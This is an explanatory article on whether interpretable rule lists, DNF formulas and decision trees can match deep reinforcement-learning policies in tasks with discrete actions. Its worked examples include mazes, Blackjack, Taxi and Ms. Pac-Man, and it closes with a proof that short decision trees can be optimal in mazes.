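# Rule-based policies in reinforcement learning: can they match deep networks where actions are discrete?

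## Policies, rules and what it means to match a deep network

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a maze, a card game or a simulated road. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Most of the best-known agents of the past decade choose their actions with a neural network, so their behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights that nobody can interpret. An older option is a set of explicit rules, such as "if a closed door is ahead, toggle it". An engineer can check such rules before anyone relies on them, but few people will accept them in place of a network if they perform much worse. Researchers have tested how well rules perform mostly in tasks where the agent picks one action from a short list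 at each step.

### A maze with four actions

Take a grid of nine cells with two inner walls. The agent starts at S and has to reach the goal, G.

```
+---+---+---+
| G         |
+---+---+   +
|           |
+   +---+---+
|         S |
+---+---+---+
```

The state is the cell the agent occupies. There are four actions (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Every move gives a reward of −1. One run from S to G is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The only route winds through all nine cells in eight moves, so the best possible return is −8. Many researchers also discount rewards, so that a reward *k* steps later counts only γ^*k* as much, with γ slightly below 1. This favours agents that reach the goal early.

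A policy is a function that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the situation, from an observation, which may be incomplete. An agent in the maze might know its row and column, or it might only detect the walls around it. *Part 1* also distinguishes discrete action spaces, as in Atari games and Go, from continuous ones, as in robot control, where an action is a list of real numbers such as motor forces. Rules suit the discrete case because each rule can end in a named action.

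### How a network picks an action

A deep policy for the maze takes the observation as input, passes it through several layers and produces four scores, one per action. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the score of action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose that in the starting cell the network gives left a score of 2, up 1, right 0 and down −1. The probabilities are then about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The agent can sample from these, going left about 64 times in 100, or always take the action with the highest score. Sampling keeps the agent exploring while it learns. After training, always taking the highest-scoring action is often better, though not always, as a corridor example below shows.

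Actor-critic methods train two functions together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a state, which is the expected return from then on. If an action leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, it has a positive advantage, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can move in one round of training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio *r* between an action's new probability and its old one, and the advantage *A*, and maximize the average of

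min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

With ε at 0.2, an action that turned out well stops gaining credit once it is 20 percent more likely than before. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the version with this limit, called clipping, averaged 0.82. The version without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than random. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as one of the most popular algorithms that learn from the current policy's own experience. PPO is also the usual baseline for rule-based policies.

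*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) with one output per action, each predicting the return that would follow that action. Training moves each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted best prediction for the next state. DQN has no separate actor, so the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, except for an occasional random one. It learns from a random sample of stored past moves so that consecutive, near-identical frames do not dominate. Across seven Atari games with between 4 and 18 actions, the same design beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

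The split between actor and critic is useful to anyone who wants rules, because the trained agent acts with the actor alone and the critic can remain an ordinary network that nobody reads. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) uses PPO to train an actor whose units can later become logical clauses, with a plain network as critic. But PPO adjusts the actor in small steps during training, and crisp true-or-false rules can't be adjusted that way. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in later cases.

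### One policy in three notations

Rules need predicates, which are statements about the state that are true or false. Five are enough for the maze: top row, middle row, bottom row, left column and right column. The best policy can then be written in several equivalent ways.

The first is one formula per action in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of several "and" clauses:

```
up:    (middle row AND right column)
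       OR (bottom row AND left column)
left:  (top row)
       OR (bottom row AND NOT left column)
right: (middle row AND NOT right column)
down:  never
```

An ordered rule list does the same work with fewer conditions, because the agent reads from the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

```
1. if middle row and right column:  up
2. if middle row:                   right
3. if bottom row and left column:   up
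4. otherwise:                       left
```

A decision tree asks one question at a time and ends in an action:

```
middle row?
  yes: right column?
         yes: up
         no:  right
  no:  bottom row?
         yes: left column?
                yes: up
                no:  left
         no:  left
```

All three give the same action in each of the eight cells where the agent has to move, but each has a different weakness. If rules 1 and 2 in the list are swapped, the agent walks into the right-hand wall of the middle row forever, so each line of the list has to be read with the lines before it. The DNF clauses have no order, and each can be read alone. However, the notation allows two of the formulas to be true at once, or all of them to be false, so a learned set of formulas needs an extra device to ensure exactly one action. A tree always gives exactly one action, because every state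 follows one path to one leaf, but it can contain repetition. Here "left" appears at two leaves, and in larger trees whole branches can recur.

### Readable policies and added explanations

Another way to make an agent less opaque is to keep the network and explain it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation that someone performs on it afterwards. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction. It counts decision trees and logic rules as intrinsically explainable, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that influenced a decision, as explanations after the fact.

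When the tree above controls the agent, a reader who has followed it knows what the agent will do in every cell, including cells the agent has never visited. A saliency map for the same maze might highlight the right-hand wall, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the agent will go up or turn back. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes deep policies as typically "essentially impossible to understand or trust" and names decision trees and rule lists as a natural remedy.

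Distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a network. The result counts as a rule policy only if the tree replaces the network, in which case any mistakes in the tree are at least visible. If the network keeps control and the tree only serves as an explanation, the tree can be wrong about the very states an inspector worries about. Even a rule policy can be too large to read, as a tree with ten thousand leaves would be. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) still lists how to measure interpretability without user studies among the field's open questions.

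### What a claim of matching requires

When a paper reports that its rules match a deep network, the value of that result depends first on what each agent could observe. Baugh and colleagues use a short corridor in which one cell reverses the controls, so that "left" moves the agent right. An agent that knows its cell number needs two rules: go left in that cell and right everywhere else. An agent that detects only the adjacent walls cannot tell the reversing cell from its neighbour, so its best policy is partly random. For that agent, Baugh and colleagues extracted a rule that goes left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419. Whether plain if-then rules are enough in this corridor therefore depends only on the observation. If a designer gives a rule agent the predicate "door ahead" while the network has to find doors in raw pixels, the designer has done part of the task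 for the rule agent. That may be a sensible way to build a system, but the resulting score can't be used to compare rules with networks.

The network must also be well tuned. Hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training (such as the size of each learning step), can determine whether it learns anything. In the Taxi task, where the agent fetches a passenger on a grid and drops them at a hotel, Baugh and colleagues found that badly chosen settings left the agent with a return of −200, because it drove around until the 200-step limit without ever trying to pick up the passenger. Almost any rule policy would match that return. Researchers should put about equal effort into tuning both methods, but those proposing a new method have an obvious motive to spend more on their own.

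An agent's results also depend on luck. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it fixes the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show a single agent that learns a simple maze almost perfectly, reaching the goal in 15 to 17 steps. When they run 30 agents with the same algorithm and settings, the best and the worst differ widely. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) work out how the number of seeds affects the risk of a wrong conclusion when comparing two algorithms. That risk can be large at the sample sizes people use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that, with five runs per task on a standard set of Atari games, a worthless change looks like an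 improvement more than half the time. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each task.

Few groups can pay for that, and not every claim needs it. In a small maze the best possible return is known, so a rule policy that attains it does at least as well as any network, however much the network's results vary across seeds. Elsewhere it is harder to show that a rule policy matches a network, because almost any two methods look alike when there are too few runs. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of a match unless the margin of error is smaller than the smallest gap that would matter.

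The choice of score can also determine which method wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games, averaging three runs per game. They reported that PPO won 30 games by average reward over the whole of training, while its closest rival, ACER, won 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO 19. The first measure rewards fast learning, while the second rewards the quality of the finished policy, which is what matters to someone who plans to deploy a fixed set of rules.

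A comparison with a deep network has to test the final rules themselves, because many methods train a rule-shaped network first and extract the rules afterwards, and the two can behave differently. In the card game Blackjack, where even good play loses slightly, Baugh and colleagues' rule-shaped network had an average return of −0.068 per hand when it sampled its actions, close to the −0.057 of an ordinary network that also sampled. The extracted rules scored only −0.099. (That figure comes from the processed network just before its translation into text, but the action probabilities agree to three decimal places.) The method of choosing actions also has to be the same. When both networks always took the highest-scoring action, the rule-shaped network reached −0.050 and the ordinary network −0.045. Comparing that −0.050 with the ordinary network's sampled score of −0.057 would make the rule-shaped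 network seem better.

### Four questions for every case

A rule policy can perform worse than a network for largely unrelated reasons, and a single score doesn't show which one applies. We can distinguish these reasons by asking four questions.

A good rule policy exists for any small, fully observed maze, because it can have one rule per cell. The maze above would need eight such rules, though the ordered list uses only four. The question of existence is substantive only for short policies. Each input to Mnih and colleagues' Atari network consists of 28,224 pixel values, so writing a rule for every possible screen is impractical. A short policy exists there only if a person or a learning process supplies predicates that capture what matters on the screen.

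Even when a rule-based policy could do a task, training may fail to find it. Baugh and colleagues could train an ordinary network on Taxi with PPO, but they found no settings that worked for their rule-shaped actor and had to distil it from the network instead. The same actor could represent a policy good enough to do the task, so the problem in that case was finding the policy through training.

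The Blackjack loss arose when the network was translated into rules. Baugh and colleagues trace it to thresholding, which replaces the network's finely graded weights with a few fixed values so that each unit can stand as a logical rule. A weight that had made only a slight difference between two actions then counts as much as any other, which changes some decisions.

Rule-based policies differ in how easily a person can read them. The corridor policy with known cell numbers has two rules, and anyone can see at a glance what the agent will do. If a policy has several hundred rules over predicates that a network invented, with names like "a_5" and "a_8", a reader would first have to find out what each predicate stands for.

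## Choosing exactly one action: what rules must guarantee

Suppose an agent in a corridor has three actions: forward, toggle (which opens a closed door) and turn right. A learning program looks for a rule for each action separately, using examples of when that action was right or wrong. It has too few examples of turning to find a rule for it. The other two rules come out as:

```
forward: NOT wall ahead
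toggle:  closed door ahead
```

A rule fires when its condition is true. On open floor only the forward rule fires, so the agent moves forward. In front of a closed door both rules fire, because a door is not a wall. In front of a wall neither fires. Even if each rule fits its own examples perfectly, the two together are not a policy, because they select exactly one action in only one of the three situations.

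A deep policy always gives the agent an action to choose, because the probabilities from its softmax add up to one. The chosen action may still be a bad one.

Both failures occur in practice. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents separately on each of two control tasks and turned each agent's recorded moves into a bank of rules. For Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, Liu divided every state variable into four ranges, so that a rule's condition is one combination of ranges, and then merged the eight banks. Together the banks contained 608 different combinations, but a single bank covered only about 35 percent of them. Only two combinations had a rule in all eight banks, and the eight rules did not all give the same action for either one. Admitting only rules with high confidence could reduce such conflicts, but when Liu tried a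 strict threshold, the resulting policies had no matching rule in any state.

### Two kinds of exclusivity

Baugh and colleagues, whose Blackjack and Taxi agents appeared in the previous section, define two separate requirements. Let b_i stand for "the policy selects action *i*", which is true or false, and let there be N actions. Logical mutual exclusivity means that exactly one of these statements is true:

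(b_1 OR b_2 OR … OR b_N) AND NOT (b_i AND b_j) for every pair i < j

The first part of the formula excludes the gap at the wall, and the second excludes the clash at the door. Probabilistic mutual exclusivity concerns p_i, the probability that b_i is true:

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N = 1

A deterministic policy needs the logical version because it must output a single action, with no later step to choose among several. A stochastic policy draws its action at random, so it needs the probabilistic version. If forward had a probability of 0.3, toggle 0.4 and turning 0, three draws in ten would produce no action. If forward had 0.6 and toggle 0.7, no way of drawing a single action could match both probabilities. The logical version would be too strict for a stochastic policy because it would allow only one action in each state. The corridor agent that cannot tell its cells apart needs both left and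 right to remain possible in the same state, since it does best by going left on some visits and right on others.

If every probability is 0 or 1, requiring the probabilities to add up to one is the same as requiring exactly one action to be true. Otherwise, a policy can meet the first requirement and still fail the second. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 add up to one, but no action is true if "true" means "more likely than not". A softmax therefore doesn't guarantee exactly one true action when the network is read as logic.

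### Four remedies at the same door

The simplest repair is to put the rules in order and let the agent stop at the first one that fires:

```
1. if closed door ahead:  toggle
2. if NOT wall ahead:     forward
3. otherwise:             turn right
```

The order of the rules settles which one applies at the door, where two conflict, and the last line gives an action at the wall, where no other rule applies. As with the maze list, the order also makes the rules harder to read, because line 2 makes sense only together with line 1. The tenth rule of a list applies only when none of the nine above it do, so its full condition has ten parts. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) gives a list of ten rules, extracted from a deep agent's play in a Mario game, that readers have to follow in order. The list did not achieve high returns when it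 controlled the agent.

Putting rules in the wrong order can also prevent one from ever applying, as happened when the first two maze rules were swapped. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026), which deals with rules for routing queries, calls this structural shadowing. Software can detect it by checking whether one condition implies another. Soft shadowing is harder to detect. It occurs when the predicates come from a classifier with varying confidence, and a high-priority rule is still applied even where the evidence for the other rule is much stronger.

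A decision tree avoids the question of order between rules:

```
wall ahead?
  yes: turn right
  no:  closed door ahead?
         yes: toggle
         no:  forward
```

A decision tree has a single path for each state, which gives logical exclusivity even in states that never came up in training, and a reader checking one state only has to follow that path. But the path may contain tests that make no difference. In the maze tree of the previous section, an agent in the middle cell of the bottom row passes three tests before it goes left: not the middle row, bottom row, not the left column. The second test is unnecessary because the tree also gives "left" in the top row. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) argues that such redundancy can grow without limit, and that people usually can't remove it by inspection.

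*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) puts DNF formulas inside a small tree to describe a DQN agent that crosses a five-by-five grid with lava in it. The network kept control of the agent, so the rules explained its policy but did not replace it. The first formula separates turning from going forward, and the second separates right from left. There is no formula for going forward, so the reader has to infer it from when the turning formula is false. Because each formula leaves only one alternative, the tree always names exactly one of the three actions, though not always the one the agent takes. The rule "turn if lava is ahead" agreed with the agent 99 percent of the time, but "turn if a wall is ahead" agreed only 58 percent. Some Atari agents choose between whole skills in a similar way, with conditions that can't overlap.

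Weights can replace both order and branches. Each rule that fires adds its weight to an action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. If the toggle rule has weight 3 and the forward rule has weight 1, the agent opens the door when both fire. At the wall every total is zero, so the agent still needs a default action. Weighted rules are harder to read than a list because the effect of each rule depends on the weights of the others that fire.

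Ranking the matching rules by confidence can also work worse than choosing among them at random. Liu found this with a merged policy on Acrobot, where the rules came from actions that the agents had sampled during training, but the test agents always took their highest-scoring action. After Liu rebuilt the rule banks from highest-scoring actions, ranking by confidence beat random choice.

The last remedy is a constraint that an action can be true only if no other action is. It does nothing for finished rules, since at the door forward and toggle would block each other and leave the agent with no action. It is useful during learning, where it can push overlapping rules apart until they look like this:

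```
forward:    NOT wall ahead AND NOT closed door ahead
toggle:     closed door ahead
turn right: wall ahead
```

This form is the easiest to read, because each rule can be read on its own. But the conditions are longer, since the forward rule now has to list its own exceptions. The guarantee is also weaker than a tree's. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that one well-known method checks for overlap only on its training data, so its rules can still clash on new inputs. They knew of no method for learning unordered rules that prevents both clashes and gaps, and they report that the task is believed to be computationally hard. Copying out each path of a decision tree as a separate rule avoids both problems but keeps the tree's redundancy.

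### A network with an "exactly one" layer

*Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023) builds the exactly-one constraint into a neural network. Its model, neural DNF-EO (for "exactly one"), assigns an input to one of several classes, which correspond to actions in a policy. One layer learns "and" clauses, and the next joins them into an "or" formula for each class. Each formula's output lies between −1 and 1, and anything above zero counts as true.

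Ordinary classification training doesn't make such formulas exclusive. It passes the class scores through a softmax and reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. This loss is small when the right score is well above the rest, but the rules are exclusive only if the other scores are also below zero. Baugh and colleagues give an example with scores of −2, 1.5 and 3, where the third class is right. The softmax gives that class a probability of 0.813, so the loss is only 0.207 and training has little left to correct. But the tanh function squeezes the same scores into the range from −1 to 1, giving −0.964, 0.905 and 0.995, so two classes count as true.

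Neural DNF-EO adds a final layer with one unit per class. Each unit multiplies the outputs of all the *other* classes by a fixed weight of −6 and adds a fixed bias, so it is positive only if all the others are false. During training, the softmax and the loss apply to this final layer. In the example above, at full strength, the layer lowers the right class's probability from 0.81 to about 0.63 and more than doubles the loss, to about 0.46, so training keeps pushing the second class's output down. The researchers remove the layer after training, and the formulas underneath should be exclusive without it.

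They tested this on up to 200 bird species, described by attributes such as crown colour. Their measure, the Jaccard index, is 1 if the model marks only the right species as true, and falls as it marks other species as true as well.

| Species | Ordinary network, read as true or false | DNF-EO after training | Rules extracted from DNF-EO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.289 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.114 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
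| 50 | 0.044 | 1.000 | 0.636 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.225 |

The ordinary network named the right species every time when it could take its highest score. Its figure of 0.010 is about what a model would get by marking a hundred species as true at once. The added layer clearly works as intended, at least until thresholding. Baugh and colleagues attribute the later losses to thresholding's failure to keep many classes exclusive. On a second dataset, of space shuttle reports to which several labels can apply at once, thresholding hardly changed the score with three labels (0.745 before and 0.754 after). *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and Baugh, 2025) later traced part of the damage from thresholding to units that hold several nested rules, and reduced it by splitting those units.

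The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Baugh and colleagues followed an existing procedure for cleaning the bird data, which gives every picture of a species the same attributes, even in the test set. The test with 20 species therefore contains at most 20 different inputs, out of 2^48 possible combinations of its 48 attributes. An agent usually meets far more states than it has actions, and the formulas must be exclusive in all of them.

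Neural DNF-EO also can't supply action probabilities. Without its final layer, the model has a separate output for each class, and these outputs need not sum to one. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three outputs in the example are about 0.02, 0.95 and 1.00, which sum to almost 2. The softmax used in training does give numbers that sum to one, but they depend on a layer that the finished rules no longer have. PPO needs action probabilities at every step, both to sample actions and to compute the ratio of new to old probabilities. In the 2025 paper, Baugh and colleagues therefore describe neural DNF-EO as providing logical but not probabilistic exclusivity, and they replace its constraint layer with mutex-tanh, an activation function that provides the probabilities.

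The 2023 paper contains no reinforcement learning experiment, but Baugh and colleagues suggest the idea as future work and call the perfect result with 20 classes a promising sign. They mention maze navigation and the driving simulator highway-env, where agents have few actions and must pick exactly one. They expected the model to be preferable to ordinary deep learning in such tasks because it enforces a single choice and its rules are readable. The 20-class result supports them on the number of actions, since few of these tasks have more than 20. But they did not yet have a way to train the model by trial and error.

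### A Pac-Man agent that does several things at once

Some rule-based agents do better without exclusive rules. Szita and Lőrincz (2007), in *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies*, built one for a version of Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while four ghosts give chase. Each of the four power dots lets the player eat the ghosts for 15 seconds. Eating ghosts accounts for 12,000 of the 13,900 points available on the first level, excluding fruit.

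The game accepts only four moves, and the rules choose among them indirectly by switching ten action modules on and off, such as "go towards the nearest power dot" or "go away from the nearest ghost". Each rule has a priority from 1 to 3, which it passes on to the module it switches on. At each new cell of the maze, the agent carries out the first rule in its list whose conditions hold. A module stays on until a rule switches it off or another module of the same priority replaces it, so up to three can be active together. The active module with the highest priority decides the direction. If it rates two directions equally, the next module breaks the tie, and if none can, the agent picks at random, so it always ends up with exactly one move.

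The best policy that the method found averaged 9,480 points over 50 games. In plain words, it has six rules:

```
[1] nearest ghost under 3 steps away:    start fleeing
[1] a safe junction is within reach:     stop fleeing
[2] no ghost is edible:                  head for a power dot
[2] some ghost is edible:                chase it
[2] few ghosts near, power dot close:    move away from the power dot
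[3] always:                              head for the centre of the dots
```

To find such policies, Szita and Lőrincz used the cross-entropy method, a form of guessing that improves with each round. They wrote 42 candidate rules by hand and gave each policy 30 slots. At the start, each slot had a one-in-two chance of holding a rule, and every rule was equally likely to fill it. In each round the program drew 1,000 policies at random, played three games with each and kept the best 50. It then moved the probabilities towards what those 50 had in common:

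new p = 0.6 × (share among the best 50) + 0.4 × (old p)

If 40 of the best 50 policies used a certain slot, its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.68. Each round also lowered the probabilities a little, which emptied slots that made no difference and so favoured short policies. After 50 rounds nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and a single policy remained. Unlike PPO, the method never has to adjust a rule slightly, so the rules can be crisp from the start, but each training run takes about 150,000 games.

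To measure what the simultaneous modules contributed, Szita and Lőrincz repeated the training so that switching on one module switched off all the others. They also tried randomly generated rules and a simpler search that repeatedly mutates a single policy.

| Search and source of rules | Several modules at once | One module at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, handwritten rules | 8,186 | 5,631 |
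| Cross-entropy, random rules | 6,382 | 5,417 |
| Mutation, handwritten rules | 5,449 | 4,415 |
| Mutation, random rules | 4,135 | 2,267 |

The restriction lowered the score in all four cases, by 31 percent for the best method. The best policy under the restriction had only two rules: head for a power dot when no ghost was edible, and otherwise chase the edible ghosts. It had no rule for avoiding ghosts.

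A complete hand-written policy scored 7,547, and five people who were not expert players averaged 8,064. The learned rules were about level with these casual players, since their 122-point lead was small compared with the spread of human scores, the middle half of which ran from 5,700 to 10,665. *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, an earlier version of the work by Szita and Lőrincz, reported 7,636 for the learned rules, with 300 policies per round instead of 1,000. None of these experiments included a deep network. The nearest comparison is a neural network that Lucas trained by evolution in 2005, which averaged 4,781 points in the full game, though differences between versions of the game make such scores hard to compare. The learned rules also benefited from human design of the modules and the measurements used in the conditions.

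The 31 percent loss arose because the restricted agent's list of actions contained only single modules, not because the agent had to choose exactly one action. Matuz and Lőrincz (2011), in *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World*, examined a similar agent, which averaged 6,680 points, and found that only six combinations of modules ever occurred. The agent was either fleeing or not, and in both cases it was approaching a power dot, moving away from one or chasing edible ghosts. If a designer put these six combinations on the list of actions, a policy could pick exactly one at each step and lose nothing.

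Combined modules make the agent harder to predict from its rules. Matuz and Lőrincz noticed it zigzagging beside power dots. One rule sent it away from a nearby power dot while few ghosts were around, and another of the same priority sent it back because no ghost was edible. As the two rules alternated, the agent in effect waited for the ghosts to come close before it ate the dot, which often let it catch more of them. No rule specified waiting, so a reader would have to trace several moves by hand to discover this behavior.

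## Mazes: a proof that a short decision tree can be optimal

A decision tree always selects exactly one action, but it may need many tests to select the best one. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that a short series of tests is enough for mazes, even on an unbounded grid. The agent knows its coordinates and moves one step at a time. The grid has d dimensions and contains k obstacles, each a box with sides parallel to the axes. As in the nine-cell maze, each step earns a reward of −1 and a blocked move leaves the agent in place.

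The theorem is that every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d). Depth is the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf, and O means "at most a constant multiple of". In a two-dimensional maze, 2^d is 4, so the depth grows at most logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

### From corner to corner

The proof is easiest to follow in a small flat maze. Here # marks two obstacles, G is the goal at (0, 0) and S is the agent's start at (8, 3). The letters a to d mark free cells.

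```
y= 7   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
y= 6   . . . . . . . . . . # # .
y= 5   . . . . . . a . . b # # .
y= 4   . . . # # # . . . . # # .
y= 3   . . . # # # . . S . # # .
y= 2   . . . # # # c . . d . . .
y= 1   . . . # # # . . . . . . .
y= 0   G . . # # # . . . . . . .
y=-1   . . . # # # . . . . . . .
y=-2   . . . # # # . . . . . . .
y=-3   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
x =    0     3     6     9     12
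```

Mansour and colleagues first extend the edges of the obstacles into lines across the whole maze. An edge runs through the free cells beside an obstacle, so the agent can walk along it. The left obstacle gives vertical lines at x = 2 and x = 6 and horizontal lines at y = −3 and y = 5. The right one gives x = 9, x = 12, y = 2 and y = 7. One more vertical line and one more horizontal line pass through the goal. The 25 crossings of these lines are the "corners", and the goal is one of them.

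The lines cut the maze into rectangular regions. No obstacle edge runs through the inside of a region, so each region is either completely blocked or completely free. Within a free region, the agent can take a shortest path between any two points by moving horizontally and then vertically.

It follows that some optimal path runs from corner to corner. On any optimal path, let p be the last point where the path reaches a new line. The path meets no other line after p, so p and the goal border the same region. Let c be the corner on p's line that is level with the goal. Going from p to the goal through c takes no more steps than going directly, because each leg covers the difference in one coordinate. The same argument applies to the earlier part of the path, with c as the goal. That part reaches fewer new lines, so repeating the argument eventually produces a path that leaves every region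 at a corner and is no longer than the original.

This reduces an infinite maze to a finite network of corners. A shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm then gives each corner's distance to the goal and the best corner to visit next.

The tree has two parts. The upper part finds the agent's region by binary search, halving the list of lines with each test. The agent at S turns out to be between x = 6 and x = 9 and between y = 2 and y = 5. The lower part compares the four corners of that region:

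| Corner | Steps from S | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (6, 5) | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| b (9, 5) | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| c (6, 2) | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| d (9, 2) | 2 | 17 | 19 |

The agent heads for a, the farthest of the four, because the route over the left obstacle starts there. The leaf holds an instruction for several moves: go left until x = 6, then up until y = 5. From a, the agent follows the stored directions from corner to corner. It therefore works through the whole tree only once, and finding each later instruction takes constant time.

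### Short decisions, large policies

With 100 obstacles, each axis has about 201 lines, two for every obstacle and one for the goal. Eight comparisons can distinguish 256 possibilities, so about eight per axis are enough to locate the region. Three more find the best of its four corners. Each decision therefore takes about 19 comparisons, which a person could check by hand in a few minutes.

The whole policy is large, however, because the same lines cut the plane into about 40,000 regions and the construction gives each region its own branch. Doubling the number of obstacles adds one comparison per axis but quadruples the number of regions. A better construction might merge many regions, since the same move often works in neighbouring ones and the inside of an obstacle needs no rules. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether a simpler policy is possible.

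The claim that mazes involve no tradeoff therefore depends on what "interpretable" means. Mansour and colleagues measure a policy's complexity by the number of tests before it reaches a decision, and by that measure they are right. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, point out that a reader may want short paths or a small tree overall, depending on the purpose. Short paths help someone investigating why the agent made a particular turn. But an engineer who has to approve the policy before anyone uses it would need to check tens of thousands of branches or trust the program that produced them.

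The tests can also be harder to read than "door ahead". Each test in the binary search compares one coordinate with one number, but the comparisons between corners can combine several coordinates. For the agent's region above, the choice between a and d depends on whether x − y is at most 7. A weighted sum of ten coordinates would be much harder to picture. A tree restricted to one coordinate per test would need extra tests to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase.

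The number of dimensions matters even more. A region has up to 2^d corners, and each comparison eliminates only one of them, so three dimensions require at most 7 comparisons while ten can require 1,023. Mansour and colleagues partly address this by showing that 2^n replaces 2^d if at most n of the starting coordinates are non-zero. They suggest that a maze could model drug doses in intensive care. If each drug is a dimension, a patient who starts on three drugs out of ten has only eight corners to compare. But 100 obstacles in ten dimensions produce about 10^23 corners, too many for any computer to run the shortest-path step, so at this size the theorem shows only that the tree exists.

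### One known maze

The construction takes the exact positions of the goal and every obstacle as input. The distances stored in the tree are correct only for that maze, so moving a wall means recomputing them. The agent never explores or learns. Because the tree is optimal, Mansour and colleagues didn't need to compare it with a network. They argue that Go and Atari games may also have good interpretable policies that nobody has found. The theorem makes that idea more plausible, but it assumes a list of obstacles, which Atari screens don't provide.

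Mansour and colleagues extend the result to one kind of noise. Suppose that every action fails with a fixed probability α and leaves the agent where it was. If V(s) is the expected number of steps from state s, and s′ is the state that a successful move leads to, then

V(s) = 1 + α·V(s) + (1 − α)·V(s′)

which simplifies to V(s) = 1/(1 − α) + V(s′). With α at 0.2, each successful move takes 1.25 attempts on average. Every route becomes longer by the same factor, so the best route stays the best and the tree needs no change. They leave other kinds of noise as an open problem.

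Sideways slips are harder because they can make it better to avoid a narrow passage. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each move has a 10 percent chance of taking the robot to an unintended neighbouring cell. The optimal policy reaches the exit in an expected 12.8 steps, but a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs depth 4 to express it. The best tree of depth 2, which has at most three tests, takes 13.3 steps, about 4 percent more. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped passage where the right direction keeps changing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which lets the tree grow with the maze, but it shows that fixing the depth in advance can make the policy slightly worse.

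### When a shallow tree can come close

A more general theory exists for classification, where a model only sorts inputs into two groups. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study how deep a tree must be to reproduce a given classifier almost perfectly using only tests from a simple family. They prove that there are just three possibilities, which can be illustrated with a disc in the plane. If each test can use only a point's height, no tree of any depth approximates the disc well. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disc as closely as desired, but the depth required has no general limit because the data may lie arbitrarily close to the disc's edge. If no data fall in a thin ring around the disc, a polygon drawn within the ring separates the two groups, so a tree of fixed depth can classify every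 point correctly.

The result is surprising because nothing lies between the last two cases. If a general limit on depth exists for a given accuracy, a single fixed depth works for every accuracy and every distribution of data. A tree of that depth may still be far too large to read, and Bressan and colleagues do not address how to compute it. Going from classifiers to policies is also a large step, because a classifier that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs is still 99 percent accurate, whereas an agent that is wrong in one cell of a maze may get stuck there forever.

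### Computing the best small tree

For a fully specified task, a program can search for the tree with the highest return among all trees of a given depth. This search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but several can handle tasks of moderate size.

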